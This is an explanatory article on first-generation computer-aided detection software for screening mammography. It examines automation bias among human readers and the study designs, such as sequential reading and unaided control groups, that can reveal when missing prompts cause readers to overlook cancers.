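# How well readers found the breast cancers that first-generation mammography CAD missed

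## First-generation CAD and how readers used it

Computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography is software that searches breast X-rays for possible signs of cancer and marks them for the person reading the images. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first such system in 1998, and ten years later US radiologists were using CAD on most of the screening mammograms that Medicare paid for. This first generation of software, from about 1998 to 2015, relied on image features that engineers had designed by hand. Later systems used deep learning, in which a neural network learns features from examples. Manufacturers presented first-generation CAD as a safety net that could help readers find more cancers without causing them to miss any they would have found alone. Later studies cast doubt on this. In a UK experiment, readers with CAD did worse than readers without it on cancers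 the software had failed to mark, and large US registry studies found no net benefit from CAD.

### The mammogram and the recall decision

A screening mammogram is for women without symptoms and normally has four views, one of each breast from above and one of each at an angle from the side. A reader (in the US a radiologist, in the UK sometimes a radiographer or a breast clinician) examines the views and decides whether to recall the woman, which means calling her back for further tests. About 95 of every 100 women whom US radiologists recall turn out not to have cancer.

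Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader recalls, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader does not recall. Neither means much alone, because a reader who recalled every woman would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

Specificity is fairly easy to measure, because nearly all the women are healthy. Sensitivity is harder, because the cancers a reader missed come to light only later. Some are interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one. Others are found at the next screen, when somebody looks back at the old film and sees that there was something on it. Some tumours leave no visible trace, so not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, therefore call an interval cancer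 a "false negative" only if an expert panel reviewed the screening films and judged that the first readers had missed something.

About five in every 1,000 US screening mammograms are from women who are diagnosed with breast cancer within the year. A radiologist who reads 2,000 mammograms a year encounters roughly ten cancers and misses one or two, so no reader could notice from experience that new software had changed their sensitivity by a few percentage points.

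UK screening uses double reading, in which two readers judge each mammogram, to reduce missed cancers. In the US, one radiologist usually decides alone. US clinics could therefore add CAD to the single reader's work, while UK researchers also wanted to know whether one reader with CAD could replace two readers without it.

### What the software marked

First-generation CAD programs searched mammograms for microcalcifications and masses. Microcalcifications are specks of calcium that appear as bright dots, and a tight cluster of them can be an early sign of cancer. Masses are dense areas, with or without lines radiating from them. The programs grouped architectural distortion, where the tissue looks pulled out of its normal pattern, with masses.

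iCAD's *SecondLook Digital for Agfa CR Labeling and User Manual* (2009) sets out the steps for one product. The program enhances the image and picks out single specks and dense areas. It treats specks as a cluster if there are at least three of them, no more than 4.1 millimetres apart, and it traces the shape of each dense area. It then computes numbers that describe each candidate, for instance how much the specks in a cluster vary in size and shape, and a classifier uses those numbers to select the candidates that most resemble cancer. Finally it compares the candidates across all four views and keeps the likeliest, up to a fixed maximum per case.

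CAD showed the reader prompts, which are marks placed on the mammogram. The best-known system, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, used a triangle for calcifications and an asterisk for a mass, according to the manual from Hologic (2008), which later owned the system. With film, a scanner first digitised the mammogram. The reader then looked at the prompts on a printout or monitor and examined the marked spots on the original film to decide whether they were cancer.

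The software detected calcifications better than masses. R2 claimed that version 2.2 of ImageChecker had a sensitivity of 98% for microcalcifications and 86% for masses, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *new version r2 technologys cad system clears fda*. On those figures, a mass was seven times as likely as a calcification cluster to go without a prompt. Hologic said the software did less well on masses wider than 2.5 centimetres and in dense breast tissue, and did not compare images with earlier mammograms. Because dense tissue also hides cancers from readers, the cancers that CAD failed to prompt were not a random sample of all cancers, and readers would be expected to find many of them difficult with or without CAD.

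Nearly all prompts were false. *Computer Aided Detection*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, cites a study in which ImageChecker placed an average of 2.06 prompts per case. For SecondLook, iCAD reported 2.17 or 2.46 false marks per four-view examination, depending on the setting, and warned that 99.6% of all marks would fall on normal tissue or benign findings. The percentage is so high because few examinations contain cancer. A thousand examinations produce more than 2,000 false prompts but contain about five cancers, which would add only ten true prompts even if the software marked every cancer in both views. Readers who used CAD every day had to learn to dismiss prompts quickly, and they were right to dismiss more than 99% of them.

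### Read first, then look at the prompts

In its approval order, part of the *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (1998) record, the FDA described ImageChecker as a system to mark regions of interest on routine screening mammograms and bring them to the radiologist's attention after the initial reading. The purpose was to reduce "observational oversights", meaning cancers that the reader never noticed. The makers did not offer CAD as a remedy for cancers that a reader noticed, considered and wrongly dismissed. According to Hologic, about half of undetected cancers were due to oversight.

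iCAD spelled out the same order of work in five steps. The radiologist reviews the woman's history and mammogram without prompts, makes an initial interpretation, turns the prompts on, looks again at the places they mark, and decides. If the first reading already gave grounds for further tests, the prompts must not change that. If there are no prompts, no second look is necessary.

A radiologist who follows this procedure strictly recalls a woman if the first reading gave reason to, or if a prompt then leads the radiologist to something she finds suspicious. Prompts can therefore only add recalls. Her sensitivity can rise but not fall for cancers that CAD prompts, and it stays the same for cancers that CAD misses, because nothing has changed at those sites since the first reading. Only her specificity can suffer, and iCAD named more false positives as the adverse effect of its product.

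This seems to be the reasoning behind the claim in ImageChecker's 1998 US labelling, which Povyakalo and colleagues quote, that "the potential for missed lesions is not increased over routine screening mammography" if the reader uses the device as labelled. A later manufacturer, Parascript, went further in its entry in a US government device database, AccessGUDID's *Parascript® AccuDetect®*, stating that the software, if used properly, "cannot cause" a radiologist to miss what she would have detected without it.

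The claim can hardly be wrong about the procedure, but it holds for readers only if they do two things that a label cannot ensure. They must do the first reading as thoroughly as they would without CAD, and they must keep to its result when the software marks nothing. In the five steps the radiologist makes an initial interpretation but does not have to record it, so nobody can tell afterwards whether she changed her mind. By 2008 and 2009 both companies were warning readers not to let the marks sway their decisions, which suggests that readers were sometimes tempted to do so. Hologic wrote that a missing mark should not dissuade a user from working up a finding, and iCAD wrote that the presence or absence of a mark should not influence the diagnostic decision "in any manner".

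### The 115 overlooked cancers

The original case for CAD came from *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Warren Burhenne, Wood and colleagues, 2000), work the FDA had already relied on when it approved ImageChecker. The researchers collected 1,083 cancers found by screening at 13 facilities. For 427 of them, an earlier screening mammogram was available that nobody had acted on. In retrospect, the researchers could see the cancer on 286 of these earlier films. Panels of radiologists then reviewed the films blind, and 115 warranted recall according to a statistical index of the radiologists' opinions. The software correctly marked 89 of the 115, or 77%.

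From this the team calculated that the original radiologists had a sensitivity of 79%, having found 427 cancers and missed 115. If all 89 marks had led to a recall, they would have found 516 of the 542, or 95%. Such a large gain understandably impressed people. The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel* reports that the FDA's outside advisers were unanimous in favour. Second Look was supported by the same kind of evidence. According to the FDA summary in Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK*, the software detected lesions that called for action in 23% of earlier examinations that radiologists had read as negative.

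But 95% is an upper limit. No radiologist had read those 115 films with the prompts in view. The calculation assumes that a reader would have recognised each of the 89 true marks among the hundreds of false ones in a normal week's work. It also assumes that the original readers had overlooked the cancers. If a reader had seen the spot and thought it harmless, a prompt there would have given her no new information.

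A deeper limitation bears directly on the labelling claim. Readers without CAD had missed all 115 cancers, so the study could not detect the harm CAD might do by leading a reader to dismiss a cancer they would otherwise have recalled. Povyakalo and colleagues class the study as an estimate of potential impact. They also object more generally that evaluations of CAD can rest on an unspoken assumption that the tool, when used as prescribed, will not make the reader's decisions worse.

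One part of the study did involve readers who used CAD. Warren Burhenne and colleagues measured the recall rates of 14 radiologists and found that they fell from 8.3% before their clinics installed the system to 7.6% after. They reasonably took this as reassurance that CAD would not cause a large increase in needless recalls. The drop is odd, however, because the labelled procedure can only raise recalls if all else stays equal. It could be due to chance, a change in the women attending, or readers ignoring most prompts or starting to dismiss findings that CAD had not marked. The recall rate alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

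The FDA toned down the wording of what the makers could claim. In February 2002, according to beudamed's *P970058 S012*, it approved new wording, which said that ImageChecker "could result in" earlier detection of up to 23.4% of the cancers that screening currently finds, among women with a previous mammogram 9 to 24 months earlier. The percentage and its confidence interval match 100 cancers out of 427, so the statement probably rests on the same films.

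### Payment, uptake and replacement

By 2001, three years after CAD was approved, US radiologists still used it on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the federal insurance programme that covers Americans aged 65 and over, increased its payment for the use of CAD. By 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, and the technology cost more than $400 million a year in the US. Most of this growth followed the payment increase, but digital mammography probably contributed too, since it was spreading in the same years and spared clinics the work of scanning film. Studies of CAD disagreed while its use grew. Among those from 2001 to 2008 that Alberdi and colleagues cite, some found that radiologists detected significantly more cancers with CAD, and others found a negligible effect.

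Since 2017, US billing codes for mammography have included CAD in the examination fee, ending the separate payment. In February 2020 the FDA reclassified ImageChecker. The rule that now applies to devices of its kind, reproduced in Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER*, requires test results showing that a device improves reader performance when readers follow the instructions. A 2025 copy of AccessGUDID's entry, *ImageChecker CAD 10.0*, still lists the product as "in commercial distribution". Newer products use deep learning, and readers use them differently. According to the summary on Innolitics, MammoScreen 4, which the FDA cleared in 2025, is a concurrent aid, so the physician sees its marks during the reading, each with a score for how suspicious the finding is.

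### When the prompt is missing

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong. Mosier and colleagues introduced the term in 1998, the year of ImageChecker's approval, in a study of pilots in a simulated flight. Alberdi and colleagues applied that study's distinction between errors of commission and errors of omission to mammography. A reader makes an error of commission by recalling a healthy woman because CAD prompted something harmless, and an error of omission by failing to recall a woman with cancer because CAD did not prompt the cancer.

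The pilots had shown that even experts can rely too heavily on an automated aid, and people can do so without trusting it much. In laboratory experiments by Skitka and colleagues, which Alberdi and colleagues also describe, students monitored a simulated flight task with an aid they knew to be imperfect and instruments they knew to be fully reliable. Many followed the aid even when the instruments contradicted it, and when the aid failed, students using it made more errors than students who had no aid.

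CAD can miss a cancer in two ways, and the term "unprompted cancer" covers both. The cancer is unmarked if CAD places no prompts anywhere on the mammogram, and incorrectly marked if it places prompts only elsewhere, on harmless tissue. Incorrectly marked cancers must be common, since the average mammogram has two false prompts. A mammogram with no prompts looks like an all-clear, and under iCAD's procedure the reading ends there. When the cancer is incorrectly marked, the reader looks again, but in the wrong places.

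A reader who misses an unprompted cancer has not necessarily made an omission error, because these cancers tend to be hard to detect and she might also have missed it in unaided reading (without CAD output). Omission loss isolates the effect of CAD. It is sensitivity in unaided reading minus sensitivity in aided reading, in percentage points, for unprompted cancers only. If readers recall 50 of 100 such cancers without CAD and 40 of the same 100 with it, the omission loss is 10 points. The 1998 labelling claim implies that the omission loss is zero.

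## Choosing a design that can show the loss

Omission loss compares two readings of the same unprompted cancers, so researchers who have only the aided reading cannot calculate it, however many of those cancers the readers missed.

Suppose a test set has 100 cancers, of which CAD prompts 80 and misses 20. Readers with CAD recall 76 of the 80 (95%) but only 8 of the 20 (40%). The missing prompts may not explain this 55-point gap, because unprompted cancers tend to be hard for readers too, and readers might have done just as badly on those 20 without CAD. The same aided results would fit an omission loss of zero if readers also recall 8 of the 20 unaided, or a loss of 10 points if they recall 10 unaided (50%, against 40% with CAD).

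Cancers that CAD misses also tend to be harder for readers to find. In *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) reanalysed a UK trial of ImageChecker in which Taylor and colleagues had 50 readers judge 60 cancers and 120 normal cases with and without CAD. Even when they read without CAD, and so couldn't have been influenced by its prompts, the readers were significantly more likely to miss the cancers that CAD had failed to prompt.

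### Reader and software as one system

Engineers sometimes guard against software faults by running two or more different programs on the same problem and comparing their outputs, so that one program can make up for another's error. In *Human-Machine Diversity in the Use of Computerised Advisory Systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) applied this idea to mammography. They modelled the reader and CAD as two parts of one system, which fails on a cancer when the reader does not recall the woman. How often the system fails depends on how often the two parts' errors coincide, and on whether a failure of one changes how the other behaves.

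To see the effect of coincidence alone, imagine an ideal reader who acts on every true prompt and whom a missing prompt does not affect. With CAD, this reader misses a cancer only if CAD fails to prompt it and the reader would have missed it alone. Let m be the probability that CAD fails on a particular cancer, and h the probability that an unaided reader misses it. Both vary from cancer to cancer, and the average rate of joint failure is

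mean(m × h) = mean(m) × mean(h) + covariance(m, h)

The covariance is positive if readers and CAD tend to miss the same cancers. Suppose that in the invented test set, unaided readers recall 72 of the 80 prompted cancers and 10 of the 20 unprompted ones. Readers then miss 18% of all cancers and CAD misses 20%, so if their errors were independent, they would both miss the same 3.6%. Here they both miss 10%, the unprompted cancers that readers don't recall. The ideal reader with CAD would therefore reach a sensitivity of 90%, not the 96.4% expected from independent errors.

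Alberdi and colleagues report real figures for the same calculation from the UK trial. Readers without CAD made 2,994 decisions about cancers and got 741 wrong. Only 314 of those errors were on cancers that CAD had correctly prompted, so perfect use of the prompts would have raised sensitivity by 10.5 percentage points and left the other 427 errors in place. CAD software can therefore improve with almost no effect on readers' final decisions if the improvement is confined to cancers they rarely miss.

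Real readers are not ideal, and the trial found no significant effect of CAD on sensitivity. They dismiss some true prompts, and a missing prompt may change what they do. If CAD correctly prompts a share s of the cancers, the prompting gain is G and the omission loss is L, then

change in sensitivity = s × G − (1 − s) × L

In the invented example, G is 5 points (from 90% to 95%), L is 10 points and s is 0.8, so sensitivity rises by 4 − 2 = 2 points, even though two in every 100 women with cancer miss a recall they would have had without CAD. L would have to exceed 20 points before CAD lowered overall sensitivity. But if half the cancers in the test set were unprompted, the same G and L would lower it by 2.5 points.

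A change in overall sensitivity is therefore weak evidence about omission loss, and the overall result from one mix of cancers does not apply to another. To address this, the model estimates the effect separately for each class of cancer and reader, then weights each estimate by how common the class is in practice. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues warn that the size of the effects probably also depends on how common cancer is among the films, and that study sets usually contain far too many cancers. Weighting corrects the mix of cases but not any resulting change in how readers behave.

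### Different readers, or the same readers twice

The simplest way to get readings with and without CAD is to give the same films to two groups of readers, only one of which uses CAD. Researchers at City University did this in 2004, with 20 readers in one group and 19 in the other. Nobody sees a film twice, so nobody can rely on memory of an earlier reading, and the unaided readers have no prompts to wait for. Both groups judge the same cases, so differences between cases cancel out.

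When different readers work with and without CAD, a CAD group that is slightly less skilled, or less ready to recall patients, will miss more cancers of every kind, and the analyst may mistake this for an effect of CAD. Random allocation at least turns the problem into chance error of a known size. If individual sensitivity on the unprompted cancers has a standard deviation of 15 points, two groups of 20 can differ by 9 points through chance alone, and a true loss of 10 points would barely exceed that. Matching the groups on years of experience helps, but it cannot rule out differences in other traits. If the CAD group does worse on unprompted cancers but as well or better on prompted ones, a general lack of skill is an unlikely explanation.

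Alternatively, each reader can judge the whole set twice, once with CAD and once without, in separate sessions. Taplin and colleagues (2006) did this with 19 radiologists and 341 mammograms. Comparing each reader with themselves removes the effect of differences between readers in skill and habitual strictness, so the same number of readers gives a more precise estimate.

A reader who remembers a tumour from the first session may recall the patient in the second whatever CAD shows, which makes the two readings more alike and the loss look smaller. Researchers therefore leave weeks or months between sessions. They also need to vary the order of the sessions, as Taylor and colleagues did by randomising it, because readers may improve with practice or become more cautious between sessions. If everyone read without CAD first, any such change would look like an effect of the software.

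A reader who recalls a cancer in the unaided session but passes it over in the aided one may also have changed their mind because the film was difficult, not because of CAD. The analyst therefore has to subtract the changes in the opposite direction. If readers miss five unprompted cancers with CAD that they recalled without it, and recall three that they missed without it, the net loss is two.

Zheng and colleagues (2004), whose experiment Alberdi and colleagues describe, also controlled the prompts. Seven radiologists read digitised mammograms in five conditions, one without prompts and four in which the researchers varied how often prompts were missing or false. If an experimenter chooses at random which cancers go without a prompt, those cancers are, on average, no harder to find than the prompted ones. The experiment can then measure how a missing prompt affects readers, but on cancers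 that are easier to find than the ones real software misses.

All these experiments differ from daily screening in ways that could affect their results. Alberdi and colleagues point out that readers in the clinic also have earlier mammograms and medical records, that UK readers often settle a case by discussion, and that readers who use the software daily have more time to learn how it behaves.

### Why sequential reading hides the loss

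Sequential reading follows the order in the manufacturers' instructions, except that the reader must record the unaided decision before looking at the prompts. It fits into a working clinic and compares the same reader's decisions on the same film, with and without prompts, minutes apart. Few designs are better for measuring how often prompts lead a reader to find an additional cancer.

In a US study, *Screening mammograms* (Morton, Whaley and colleagues, 2006), radiologists read 21,349 mammograms from 18,096 women, first without CAD and then with its output. The first readings led to 2,101 recalls and 105 diagnosed cancers. After looking at the CAD output, the radiologists recalled another 199 women, eight of whom had cancer. This increased the number of cancers found by 7.6% and raised the recall rate from 9.84% to 10.77%.

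Freer and Ulissey (2001) had reported a larger gain among 12,860 women at a centre in Texas. One of two experienced radiologists first read each mammogram without seeing the CAD analysis, according to CancerNetwork. The review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* reports that the radiologists found 41 cancers alone and 49 with CAD, an increase of 19.5%, and that the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%.

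In UK screening, Khoo and colleagues (2005) likewise had readers record a decision before and after seeing the prompts. CAD added only 1.3% to the sensitivity of a single reader, while double reading added 8.2%.

None of these gains is evidence against an omission loss. Morton and colleagues report that CAD correctly marked 86 of the 113 cancers and left 27 unmarked. If prompts led the radiologists to the eight extra cancers, as the procedure implies, then the radiologists had already recalled all 27 women with unmarked cancers at the first reading. By the same reasoning, the radiologists in Freer and Ulissey's study found all nine cancers that CAD missed, since CAD detected 40 of the 49.

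The scores are perfect because of how the researchers counted cancers. When a radiologist misses a cancer at the first reading and CAD does not prompt it, nobody has a reason to recall the woman, so her cancer is not counted. For the same reason, the 92.9% that Morton and colleagues report for radiologists working without CAD is a share of the cancers this screening found, not a true sensitivity. Double reading reduces the undercount a little, since the second reader may catch what the first missed, but not if both have come to rely on the prompts.

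A test set with known outcomes solves the counting problem, and Elodia Cole and colleagues used this approach in 2014. *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance* (Yee, 2014) reports that 14 radiologists read 300 cases with SecondLook and 15 others read a different 300 with ImageChecker. Half the cases in each set were cancers, and the radiologists rated each case first without CAD and then with it.

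| | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecondLook readers, without CAD | 0.71 | 49% | 89% |
| SecondLook readers, with CAD | 0.72 | 51% | 87% |
| ImageChecker readers, without CAD | 0.71 | 51% | 87% |
| ImageChecker readers, with CAD | 0.72 | 53% | 86% |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen case without cancer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. None of the group differences was statistically significant, though four readers in each group improved significantly.

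Readers kept their original ratings in 97.6% of cases with SecondLook and 98% with ImageChecker. SecondLook detected 75% of the cancers and its readers recalled 49% unaided, so at least 26 of every 100 cancers were detected by the software but missed by the average reader. Yet sensitivity rose by only two points. If readers who have just recorded a decision so rarely revise it when a true prompt appears, few are likely to revise it because a prompt is absent.

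Even when readers discard a finding after seeing the CAD output, the scoring rule can hide the change. *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography* reports results for chest X-rays under two rules. Sensitivity rose from 65% to 69% when CAD could only add findings, but only to 66% when readers could also discard findings they had already made. None of these differences was significant, but they illustrate the problem, because the first rule still counted discarded nodules as detected. A later test of AI-based software, *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*, kept the sequential order but allowed its seven radiologists to remove recalls as well as add them, and a proctor recorded each change.

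That repair does not help if CAD has already affected the first reading. A reader who expects prompts may search less before recording a decision. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues describe a related possibility, in which readers who are unsure about a finding provisionally choose not to recall because more information is coming. These readers follow the instructions and never withdraw a recall, but if CAD does not prompt the cancer, they do not make the recall they would have made without it.

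The effect on the results can be large. The table below shows an invented test set in which the readers relax slightly before they see the prompts.

| | Of 80 prompted cancers | Of 20 unprompted cancers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled in a separate unaided session | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Recalled at the first stage of sequential reading | 68 | 8 | 76 |
| Recalled after seeing the prompts | 76 | 8 | 84 |

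Readers using CAD find two more cancers than in a real unaided session, but with an omission loss of 10 points. A sequential study would instead compare the last two rows and show a gain of eight cancers and no omission loss, because its first reading is relaxed.

That readers relax in this way is a conjecture. The bias could run in the other direction, since people who know that researchers will compare their first decision with the software's may take more care than usual. A sequential study cannot settle this. Researchers would need to have the same people read the same films in a separate session, with no prompts shown afterward.

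### Before and after a clinic installs CAD

Comparing a clinic's results before and after it installs CAD, as Warren Burhenne and colleagues did with recall rates, has one great advantage over a laboratory study. The earlier readings really were unaided, and the later ones reflect the habits radiologists formed while using CAD daily. If those habits include a less careful first reading, its effect counts against CAD, as it should.

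But other things change between the two periods. Clinics hire new staff, and many moved from film to digital mammography in the same years they adopted CAD. The mix of women screened also changes. A clinic that screens many women for the first time will find more cancers, because a first screen picks up tumours that have built up over several years. A comparison with clinics that lack CAD can help account for general trends, although clinics that choose to buy it may differ from those that do not.

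To measure omission loss specifically, researchers would also have to run the software on the older films to find which cancers it would have failed to prompt, and trace the interval cancers from both periods. The study would also have to be very large. With five cancers per 1,000 mammograms and software that prompts 80% of them, there is one unprompted cancer per 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 50% to 40% at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs nearly 390 unprompted cancers in each period, or about 390,000 mammograms before CAD and as many after.

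### Choices that change the estimate

Two teams can analyse the same readings and calculate different losses, so a paper has to state several decisions that are easy to leave out.

One design choice is what counts as a correct prompt. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a test in which 19 radiologists read 120 cases, 31 of them with interval cancers. CAD marked the site of the cancer in at least one view in 16 of the 31 cases, or 52%. When each film was counted separately, CAD marked 18 of the 43 visible abnormalities, or 42%. A cancer marked in only one of its two views counts as prompted in the count by case, but as partly unprompted in the count by film. Researchers should set the rule, including how close to the tumour a prompt must fall, before they look at any reader's decisions.

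Researchers also have to choose whether to score readers by case or by lesion. Scoring by case counts any recall of a woman with cancer as correct, while scoring by lesion also requires the reader to have found the tumour. Alberdi and colleagues checked the readers' written reports from the UK trial of ImageChecker and found that about 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer were based on something else in the mammogram. The share was similar with and without CAD, but the distinction matters most for incorrectly marked cancers. A false prompt can lead a reader to recall a woman for harmless tissue while missing her tumour, and scoring by case would count this as a success and understate the omission loss. Follow-up tests might still find the tumour, so it is best to have both figures.

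The number of unprompted cancers often matters more than the size of the whole study. If software prompts 90% of the 60 cancers in a test set, only six are unprompted, and dividing those into unmarked and incorrectly marked cancers makes each group even smaller. Researchers can add more cancers that CAD missed, but if they add too many, readers may notice that the software misses unusually many and trust it less than they would at work.

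A paper also has to report specificity in both arms. In the interval-cancer test, CAD raised sensitivity from 32.2% to 42.1%, but it also raised recalls among women without cancer from 16.9% to 23.9%, and all 19 radiologists recalled more women overall. With omission loss, both rates can fall instead, because readers who take a missing prompt as reassurance may recall fewer women with unprompted cancers and fewer women without cancer. Anyone evaluating CAD needs to weigh the missed cancers against the false recalls avoided.

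Finally, the analysis must allow for variation among cases as well as among readers. Twenty readers who judge nine unprompted cancers make 180 decisions, but about only nine cancers. If the effect of CAD varies from one cancer to another with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over nine of them has a standard error of nearly 7 points, and adding readers will not reduce it. Methods for multi-reader, multi-case studies treat both readers and cases as samples from larger populations, so their confidence intervals are usually wider.

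Older papers did not always account for repeated readings by the same radiologists or of the same cancers. Alberdi and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 23.2% to 26.3% for the unaided error rate of 24.7% in the UK trial. That is the width you get by treating all 2,994 decisions as independent, but they concerned only 60 cancers. Similarly, the 589 readings of cancers in the interval-cancer test came from only 19 radiologists and 31 women.

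## Different readers, same cancers: the UK experiment

In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) needed to estimate the probability that a reader using CAD misses a cancer that CAD has also missed. They wanted this number for their model of reader and software, not to measure omission loss. They could not estimate it from the UK trial of 50 readers, because CAD had missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers, and very few of those 16 were unmarked. So for Study 1 they assembled a new set of 60 cases, in which CAD missed 20 of the 30 cancers, and had 20 readers judge the cases with CAD.

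The readers recalled only 52% of the cancers. In the earlier trial, readers with CAD had averaged 76%. Without unaided readings, nobody could tell how much of the difference was due to CAD. The team therefore ran Study 2, in which 19 other readers judged the same films without CAD and recalled 68% of the cancers.

### A test set made to look familiar

The team made Study 1 look like a continuation of the trial so that readers would not notice how many more cancers CAD was missing. All 20 readers (12 radiologists, seven radiographers and one breast clinician, from three screening centres) had taken part in the trial. The team gave them the same instructions as before, to read the films first and then look at the prompts on a paper printout, and did not tell them that the software would do worse this time.

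The films came from a collection that R2 Technology had used to train ImageChecker, and the team made sure that the software version used in the trial had processed them. The new set had as many cases as each of the trial's three sets and only slightly more cancers than any of them.

| Number of cases | Each set in the earlier trial | New set |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked cancers | 11–13 | 10 |
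| Incorrectly marked cancers | 2–5 | 11 |
| Unmarked cancers | 1–2 | 9 |
| Normal cases with prompts | 29–34 | 12 |
| Normal cases without prompts | 6–11 | 18 |

The team deliberately kept the number of correctly marked cancers close to the old range. Readers who see about as many correct prompts as before have less reason to suspect that anything has changed.

Readers could have distinguished the new set from the earlier ones because 27 of its 60 mammograms carried no prompts, compared with about seven to 13 in each earlier set. The text of the paper gives CAD's specificity on the new set as 27%, within the trial's range, but 18 of the 30 normal cases had no prompts, which is 60%. Some readers commented that there were fewer distracting prompts, which fits the higher figure.

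Those comments come from a questionnaire that ten of the 20 readers returned. Eight of the ten thought the new set had the same share of cancers as the old sets or a smaller share, and eight found the cases as easy or easier. Five found the prompts more useful than before. Four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers, when it had missed about twice as many. Alberdi and colleagues take this as a strong indication that some readers did not notice how badly CAD was doing, which is fair but concerns only a few people. The paper does not give the other six answers about missed cancers, and the ten readers who did not return the questionnaire may have been more or less observant. Any readers who did notice probably trusted the software less, which would make the measured loss too small.

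### What the two groups got right

The 19 readers in Study 2 also came from three UK centres. Six were radiologists, seven were radiographers and six were breast clinicians. Eleven of them had taken part in the earlier trial. The table shows each group's share of correct decisions.

| Correct decisions | Without CAD (19 readers) | With CAD (20 readers) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked cancers (9) | 46% | 21% | −25 |
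| Incorrectly marked cancers (11) | 66% | 53% | −13 |
| Correctly marked cancers (10) | 90% | 81% | −9 |
| All cancers (sensitivity) | 68% | 52% | −16 |
| Normal cases (specificity) | 86% | 90% | +4 |

The raw omission loss is therefore 25 points on the 9 unmarked cancers and 13 points on the 11 incorrectly marked ones, and both losses were statistically significant. The average loss over all 20 unprompted cancers is (9 × 25 + 11 × 13) / 20, or about 18 points. The 9-point fall on correctly marked cancers was not significant, and the rise in specificity was nearly significant.

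Individual readers' sensitivity ranged from 27% to 70% in the group with CAD and from 50% to 87% in the group without. Leaving out the reader who scored 27% would raise the CAD group's average by little more than a percentage point, so that reader alone does not explain the difference between the groups.

Results were most lopsided for the cancers that CAD did not mark. Of the 20 readers using CAD, 16 recalled one of the women with these cancers, but at most two recalled each of seven others. Two of the seven were recalled by none of the 20, although six unaided readers had recalled one and four had recalled the other.

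That description covers eight unmarked cancers, but the paper's table has nine. Nine is probably right, because the percentages for each class average to the published totals of 68% and 52% if nine cancers were unmarked and 11 incorrectly marked. With eight and 12, the totals would be 69% and 54%. The text and table still don't quite agree, though. Readers using CAD made at most 26 correct decisions on the eight cancers in the text, but 21% of the 180 decisions on all nine is about 38. Allowing for rounding, at least 11 of the 20 readers must therefore have recalled the ninth cancer, yet according to the text, a majority recalled only one unmarked cancer.

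The team's conference abstract, *Automation bias in medical decision making* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005), contains a larger slip. It gives the result for unmarked cancers as "46% vs. 88%", which would be a loss of 42 points. In the full paper, unaided readers scored 46% on unmarked cancers and 88% on normal cases without prompts, so the abstract seems to compare two figures from the same group. Both abstracts also give the share of cancers that CAD missed as 50%, when it was 20 out of 30. The tables are the safer source for anyone citing the experiment.

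### Were the groups alike?

The team could not allocate readers at random because it thought of Study 2 only after seeing the results of Study 1. Alberdi and colleagues write that they would have preferred random allocation, and that the two groups were equivalent in experience and professional qualifications. The equivalence was loose, since radiologists made up 60% of the group with CAD and 32% of the group without. Their qualifications should have favoured the group with CAD, but radiologists may also recall fewer women. The materials also differed slightly, since the unaided readers received an outline diagram of the breasts instead of the printout.

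The order of events could also have biased the comparison. The team recruited a control group because the first group had done surprisingly badly. If that was partly due to bad luck in the choice of readers, a new group would probably have done better even with CAD.

On the ten cancers that CAD marked correctly, readers with CAD did 9 points worse than readers without it. A missing prompt cannot explain that gap. If it measures a general difference between the groups, subtracting it from the raw losses leaves about 16 points on unmarked cancers, 4 on incorrectly marked ones and 9 over all 20.

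The subtraction assumes that true prompts had no effect on readers. If they raised the CAD group's sensitivity by 3 points, the underlying gap between the groups was 12 points and the losses shrink to 13, 1 and 6. The subtraction also assumes that the gap existed before readers used CAD. If using CAD makes readers less willing to recall anyone, whatever it marks, then the 9 points are an effect of CAD, and subtracting them removes part of the real loss. The 9-point figure is also uncertain, since the difference was not significant.

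Some correction is still better than none. In the earlier trial, CAD correctly marked about 70% of the cancers. With that proportion marked, the uncorrected differences imply that CAD would lower sensitivity by about 12 points, but the trial found no significant change.

### A stricter threshold for recall

Readers with CAD recalled fewer women than unaided readers in every category of case. They recalled 8% of normal cases with false prompts, compared with 13% for unaided readers. For normal cases without prompts, the rates were 6% and 12%. The two groups seem to have had different recall thresholds, meaning the level of suspicion at which a reader calls a woman back.

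The simple subtraction has a weakness, because a difference in threshold does not change the recall rate by the same number of points in every class. In the usual model of such decisions, each mammogram arouses some degree of suspicion, and the reader recalls the woman if it exceeds the threshold. If suspicion within each class follows a bell curve, a stricter threshold lowers the recall rate most where readers were recalling about half the women, and less where they were recalling nearly all or nearly none. Unaided readers recalled 46% of the unmarked cancers and 90% of the correctly marked ones, so the same shift in threshold would lower the recall rate more for the unmarked cancers.

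False recalls of normal cases fell from 14% to 10%, which corresponds to raising the recall threshold by 0.20 standard deviations. That shift alone would reduce recall of unmarked cancers from 46% to 38%. The readers with CAD recalled 21%, so the shift leaves 17 percentage points of the drop unexplained.

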